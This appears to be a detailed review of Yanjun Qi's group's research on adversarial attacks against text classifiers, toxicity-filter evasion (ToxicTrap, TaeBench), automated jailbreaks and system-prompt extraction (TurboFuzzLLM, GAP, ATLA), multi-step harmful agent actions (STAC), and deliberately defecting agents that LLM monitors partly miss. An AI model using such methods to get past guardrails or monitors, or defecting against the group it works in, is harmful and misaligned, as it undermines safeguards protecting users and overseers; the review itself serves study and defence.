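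Ranking words by deletion succeeded 33.7% of the time against BERT on Yelp reviews in the search space with the lowest success rates, and took 189 queries per success. Beam search with *b* = 8 reached 42.7% with 5,546 queries, and particle swarm optimisation reached 47.2% with 20,279. Over all the tests, particle swarm optimisation averaged 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, but its success rate was only 1.2% higher. The 6.3 average excludes one extreme case; including it would raise the ratio to 10.8.

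Yoo and colleagues recommended beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and word ranking for longer texts or when time is short. For long texts with no limit on time, they suggested beam search or particle swarm optimisation. The choice of search space mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Plain greedy search against BERT on Yelp succeeded 39.5% of the time in one space and 93.2% in another, so a researcher who changes the constraints along with the algorithm can easily mistake the effect of looser constraints for a better algorithm.

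### Retraining with A2T

Adversarial training needs many adversarial examples, and the early results for text were mixed. In one TextAttack experiment, training a small network against TextFooler raised its accuracy under that attack from 2% to 30% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 77% to 62%. In the reevaluation study, Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to one copy of a training set and 825 TFAdjusted examples to another. Neither addition made BERT significantly more robust.

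Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, thought that cost had kept researchers from testing the method properly. Their procedure, A2T (Attacking to Training), chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average of

*L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + α *L*(θ, *A*(θ, *x*, *y*), *y*),

where *L* is the model's error on a text *x* with correct label *y*, and *A* is the attack that alters *x*. They set α to 1, which gives the original and the altered text equal weight.

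Yoo and Qi reduced the computation and memory the attack needs. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time, which requires a run of the model for every word. A2T has white-box access to the model it is training, so it can rank all the words from the gradient after one forward and one backward pass. It also checks sentence similarity with a smaller encoder that needs a tenth of the memory. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi saved more time by generating new examples only once per pass through the training data, and for only 20% of the texts.

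They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on four datasets. The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

Ordinary accuracy rose slightly in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, so A2T largely avoided the loss of accuracy seen in the TextAttack experiment. It also made four attacks not used in training less successful in 30 of 32 comparisons, but often by very little. TextFooler still succeeded on 90.6% of the film-review sentences. Some of those successes probably changed the meaning of the sentence, as the reevaluation study had found, and a model should not be trained to ignore such changes.

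The A2T results also show that testing a retrained model on old adversarial examples can overstate its robustness. The retrained BERT correctly classified 94% of the IMDB examples that TextFooler had created against the original model. When Yoo and Qi ran TextFooler again, this time against the retrained model, the attack succeeded 66% of the time.

### Explanations and internal tests

Three other studies from Qi's group examined more than the predicted label. Sinha and colleagues measured how fragile explanations are by searching for the synonym swaps that most disrupted an explanation method's ranking of important words without changing the prediction. In one test on film reviews, with fewer than 10% of the words changed, the correlation between the old and new rankings averaged 0.65, where 1 means an identical order. Random swaps gave 0.80, so some of the instability occurs even when no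 attacker chooses the swaps.

In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) recorded which ranges of internal values a set of test sentences produced in a model, focusing on important words and word pairs. They discarded any sentence that added no new ranges, which shrank the test sets by 64% on average. They also reported that the smaller sets exposed 13% more failures, but that figure uses the best of ten filter settings for each test. Averaged over all ten, the failure rate rose by 1.55 percentage points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa, so the method's clearer benefit is that it reduces the amount of testing.

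*Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (Sekhon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an added layer intended to make the model itself easier to explain. The layer learns which pairs of words matter together, such as "refreshingly" and "different", and mixes information between them before the rest of the network processes the text. It raised an LSTM's accuracy on a five-way sentiment task from 43.84% to 46.47%, while BERT's gains were all below one percentage point.

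## Safety tests of toxicity filters, large language models and agents

After Qi joined Amazon in 2022, she and her colleagues there tested toxicity classifiers, which face real adversaries. They later tested language models and agents.

### ToxicTrap

ToxicTrap is a set of attacks that alter abusive text until a classifier labels it harmless. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, which first appeared at a 2023 conference, built it with TextAttack. Many earlier attacks counted any wrong label as a success. That would be too generous here, because a website will still remove a threat that its classifier mistakes for an insult. Some toxicity classifiers can also give one comment several labels at once, and the attacker has to get rid of all of them. For such a classifier *F* and an abusive text *x*, the altered text *x′* must therefore satisfy

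*F*_benign(*x′*) = 1  and  *F*ₜ(*x′*) = 0 for every toxic label *t*,

where 1 means that the classifier applies the label and 0 that it does not.

The team attacked three classifiers based on BERT or its smaller version, DistilBERT. The table shows the results for the settings they recommend, which combine synonyms with small spelling changes.

| Classifier | Attack success rate | Average share of words changed |
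|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or harmless | 99.27% | 6.8% |
| Wikipedia comments, several labels at once | 98.75% | 7.0% |
| Tweets (harmless, offensive or hateful) | 72.23% | 19.4% |

The attack was supposed to change at most 10% of the words. It exceeded this limit in tweets, probably because one word can be more than 10% of a short text. Bespalov and colleagues reported no human check that the altered texts were still abusive, and some may not have been. In one tweet, the attack replaced a swear word describing an arena tour with "lousy", so a classifier that no longer labels the tweet offensive is arguably right.

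Adversarial training on ToxicTrap examples cut the attack's success rate against the tweet classifier from 72% to 11%, with no loss of ordinary performance. Training instead on examples from five other attacks cut the rate to 6%, but the classifier then did worse on ordinary tweets. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.730 to 0.685. The team measured both success rates by running the attack afresh against the retrained classifier.

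### TaeBench

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) built *TaeBench*, a large collection of checked examples, because of doubts about whether altered texts are still abusive. They ran 25 attacks, including 20 versions of ToxicTrap, against three classifiers of their own, then put the results through four automatic filters. After each filter, human annotators judged a random sample of 200 examples.

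| Step | Examples left | Still toxic, by human judgement | Natural, by human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the attacks | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove exact duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Remove grammar errors | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Remove text that is no longer toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The second filter used a grammar checker, and the third used a classifier trained on about 2,400 human judgements of naturalness. The last filter kept a text only if both a small language model given five worked examples and a classifier trained on human labels classified it as toxic. This filter would keep an insult in which "knucklehead" had replaced "imbecile". It should reject a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle if an attack had changed the phrase to "capable geeks".

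Most of the reduction came from removing duplicates. The filters improved quality only modestly, and with samples of 200, some of the measured improvement could be due to chance. About one in seventeen examples in the finished TaeBench collection was still not toxic, so a moderation system that lets a few percent of the collection through may be correct to do so.

Zhu and colleagues tried the collection on four existing filters. They also made a smaller set of harmless comments, altered to look toxic to a classifier, to measure false alarms. These are the results for the Wikipedia comments:

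| Filter | Toxic examples missed | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 36.2% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails, with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9% | 60.3% |

The filters rank differently in the second column. NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest toxic examples but flagged most of the harmless ones, while Llama Guard did the opposite. Both columns are for text altered to cause errors, so neither gives the error rate on ordinary comments.

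Retraining on TaeBench reduced the share of toxic examples that a DistilBERT classifier missed from 75.0% to 14.6%, and the share that Detoxify missed from 54.3% to 23.3%. But the false alarm rate on altered harmless comments rose from 56.4% to 75.1% for DistilBERT and from 1.6% to 23.0% for Detoxify. Both models had apparently learned to treat signs of tampering as signs of abuse. When the team added altered harmless comments to the training data in equal numbers, Detoxify's false alarm rate fell to 4.0%, and it still missed only 22.9% of the toxic examples.

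Filtering the examples added little to these gains. Training on an equal number of unfiltered examples cut the share of missed examples to 16.6% for DistilBERT and 22.9% for Detoxify, and the Detoxify result was slightly better than with TaeBench. The test examples also came from the same 25 attacks as the training examples, and the team did not run new attacks on the retrained models. Yoo and Qi's A2T experiments had already shown how much such testing can overstate a retrained model's robustness. TaeBench is therefore more useful for testing moderation systems than for training them.

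### Jailbreaks of language models

In 2025 Qi's group published three automated methods for finding jailbreaks: TurboFuzzLLM, GAP and ATLA. All three reported success rates close to 100%.

In *TurboFuzzLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a black-box attack with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The attack succeeded on 98% of the requests against GPT-4o and on all of them against GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small Gemma models from Google. It succeeded on 80% against an older version of GPT-4 and on 99.5% against R2D2, a model adversarially trained to resist a different attack.

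These figures are the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked. The program could make 4,000 attempts in all, or 20 per request. Against GPT-4o it needed about 20 attempts per success, so roughly 95% of attempts failed. This failure rate does little to protect a model, since an attacker can easily make many attempts, but it could let a service detect the attack by counting refusals.

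*Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) describes GAP, a method for producing jailbreaks that read like ordinary writing, which makes them harder for guardrails to spot. In tests on 50 harmful requests, GAP's reported success rates were 96% against GPT-3.5 and 100% against small Gemma and Qwen models. TAP, an older method, averaged 83% on the same three models. Part of GAP's lead came from using a larger language model to write the attacks, but it still averaged 95% when it used the same one as TAP. Attacks that used images succeeded against GPT-4o at most 46% of the time.

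ATLA needs white-box access during its search, but the triggers it finds often work on other models. In *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, Wang and Qi (2025) reported that ATLA achieved nearly 100% success with 80% fewer queries than earlier methods. They also used ATLA to extract system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model.

All the models named in the first two studies date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old by late 2026. The results are good evidence that safety training at that time failed under persistent automated attack, but they don't show how often current models fail. Goel and colleagues left out results for other companies' models because of "business constraints", and Schwartz and colleagues gave a similar reason for not testing Claude, Gemini and Llama. Neither study published results for an Amazon model.

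### Using jailbreaks to improve defences

Goel and colleagues retrained Gemma 7B on 1,171 successful jailbreaks, each paired with a safe answer. A new run of TurboFuzzLLM then succeeded on 26% of the 200 requests, down from 100%, and needed about 76 attempts per success instead of 7. The training data included jailbreaks for all 200 requests, so the model may partly have learned to refuse those particular requests. The team did not report whether the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

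Schwartz and colleagues used GAP's output to retrain Prompt Guard, a small classifier that screens messages before they reach a language model. On average over three test sets, the share of harmful messages it caught rose from 37% to 78%, and its accuracy from 28% to 79%. The headline gain of 184% in accuracy is due in large part to the original classifier's very low accuracy. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the original flagged 14% of the harmful messages and 95% of the harmless ones. Reversing its verdicts would have caught 86% of the harmful messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, about as good as the retrained version's 88% and 6%.

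Even after retraining, only one in five of the ToxicChat messages that Prompt Guard flagged was harmful. On a test set from OpenAI, its false alarms rose from 44% to 56%. The improvement on GAP's own kind of attack is more convincing, with Prompt Guard catching 86% of harmful messages instead of 65% and false alarms falling from 96% to 5%. So the method can be used to train a guardrail to recognise a known family of jailbreaks, but the evidence that it improves moderation in general is weak.

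### How reliable the automated judges are

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a language model's answer to a harmful request has to be judged harmful or not. Researchers have thousands of answers to score, so they use another model, called the judge. Goel and colleagues used a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for the purpose. Schwartz and colleagues used GPT-4, both to guide the search and to score the result, and acknowledged that a different judge might have given different success rates.

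*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of a set of 400 answers. The best judge, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, reached 92.3%. JADES's developers had created that set, which may have favoured it, but it also came first on a second set from another team. The second set excluded refusals and contained only answers whose harmfulness was harder to judge. More than a third of the jailbreaks that the weakest judge counted as successful on that set were failures according to the human labels.

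False successes matter more when an attacker gets many attempts. Suppose that a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false success in 20 failed attempts is then

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%,

and with an error rate of 5% it is 64%. The real effect is probably smaller, because judges seldom mistake a plain refusal for help. But a program that keeps trying until the judge records a success will tend to find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

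Human scoring would probably lower the near-perfect rates somewhat, but it would be unlikely to change the conclusion that the models were easy to jailbreak. If a fifth of the recorded successes against GPT-4o were false, the attack would still have worked on 78% of the requests. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the rates themselves when the same judge scores both methods. For example, TurboFuzzLLM scored 98% against GPT-4o, while the program it was based on scored 28% with the same judge and the same limit on attempts.

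An attack's success rate can mislead even if the judge makes no mistakes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attacks and 5 defences for their review *SoK* and found that other measures often contradicted conclusions drawn from success rates alone. They point out that an attack with a high rate may not work consistently when repeated, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and so need different defences.

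### Agents that use tools

Like chatbots, agents can do harm through what they write, but they can also do harm through the actions they take. Three of the 2026 papers listed on Yanjun Qi's ACL Anthology author page are about agents.

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) showed that a series of actions can be harmful even when each action looks harmless. As an invented example, an agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder and later make the folder public. Either action could be routine, but together they leak the list. A guardrail that checks one request or action at a time has no reason to block the agent before the last step, and may not block it even then.

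The team tested agents on 483 such cases, covering ten kinds of failure, and the attack success rate was above 90% in most settings. Existing defences that add safety instructions to the agent's prompt gave limited protection. A new defence prompt, which has the agent reason about the effects of its actions, cut the success rate by up to 28.8% and gave the strongest protection at the start of a conversation. An attack with a 90% success rate would still succeed more than 60% of the time after a cut of that size, whether the 28.8% is a proportion or percentage points.

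The advantage then shrank sharply when the attacker adapted to the defence, much as Feature Squeezing had become less effective under adaptive attacks. ToolShield, a defence that uses past experience, held up better over long conversations. Li and colleagues concluded that a defence has to account for the whole sequence of actions and their combined effect. This seems right but is demanding in practice, since the defence must track earlier steps and work out what they make possible.

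### Agents that work together

Companies also combine several agents in one system, where one badly behaved agent can spoil the work of the rest. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated this with agents that share a limited resource. If the agents take too much, the resource runs out and the system collapses. Groups of cooperative agents lasted all 12 rounds without overusing the resource, but any kind of uncooperative behaviour the researchers studied could make the system collapse within 1 to 7 rounds.

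The researchers deliberately made the agents uncooperative, using categories from game theory, so the experiment measures the damage such agents can do but not how often they would appear on their own. Human evaluators judged about 97% of the simulated behaviour realistic. A system with spare resources, or with a rule limiting what each agent can take, might survive longer. Language models acting as monitors caught some kinds of uncooperative behaviour but largely missed others, which is the more worrying result for developers.

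In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents how they related to each other, for example with trust or scepticism. In a shared-resource game, more positive relations generally helped the group manage the resource. But on questions with a correct answer, agents with wholly positive relations were usually less accurate than agents told nothing about their relations. In some conditions, both agreement and errors increased. The researchers recommend leaving such instructions out when accuracy matters most, unless tests show that they help.

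### Guardrails at Amazon and views on policy

While publishing these attacks, Qi also worked on products meant to stop them. She says in her CV that she launched more than ten product features, including Bedrock's guardrails. Goel and colleagues give better guardrails as one purpose of TurboFuzzLLM and thank Bedrock's science teams for their support. The connection to Bedrock gave the group a practical reason to care about false alarms and the cost of testing. It also gave Amazon an interest in the results, and neither TaeBench nor the GAP study tested Amazon's own guardrails.

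The main public policy document Qi co-authored is *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), which summarised a one-day workshop held at Google in October 2023. Its 14 authors came from universities, Google and two US defence research bodies, and they did not claim to cover the subject fully.

They mainly argue that generative AI has advanced faster than safety measures, so governments are asking for assurances that the technology can't yet provide. They describe three approaches. The European Union sets stricter rules for riskier uses, China holds providers responsible for what their public services produce, and the United States concentrated on national security and the monitoring of advanced models. The American part is out of date because it rests on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They leave open whether current technology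 allows a developer to satisfy all three sets of rules, which is necessary to serve all three markets.

The report also argues that alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, lags behind capability and lacks a clear metric. It recommends risk-based rules, sharing information about failures, and safeguards outside the model. Workshop participants looked to the US military for ideas about such safeguards, because armed forces routinely handle dangerous equipment that nobody can make completely safe and rely on procedures to limit the risk. The jailbreak results support the case for outside safeguards, since they show how little a developer could rely on a model's own refusals, but the TaeBench results show that outside safeguards also fail.

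The report summarises a group discussion and does not separate Qi's views from those of the other 13 authors, so not all of it can be attributed to her. Her own research summary is narrower and covers testing rather than regulation.
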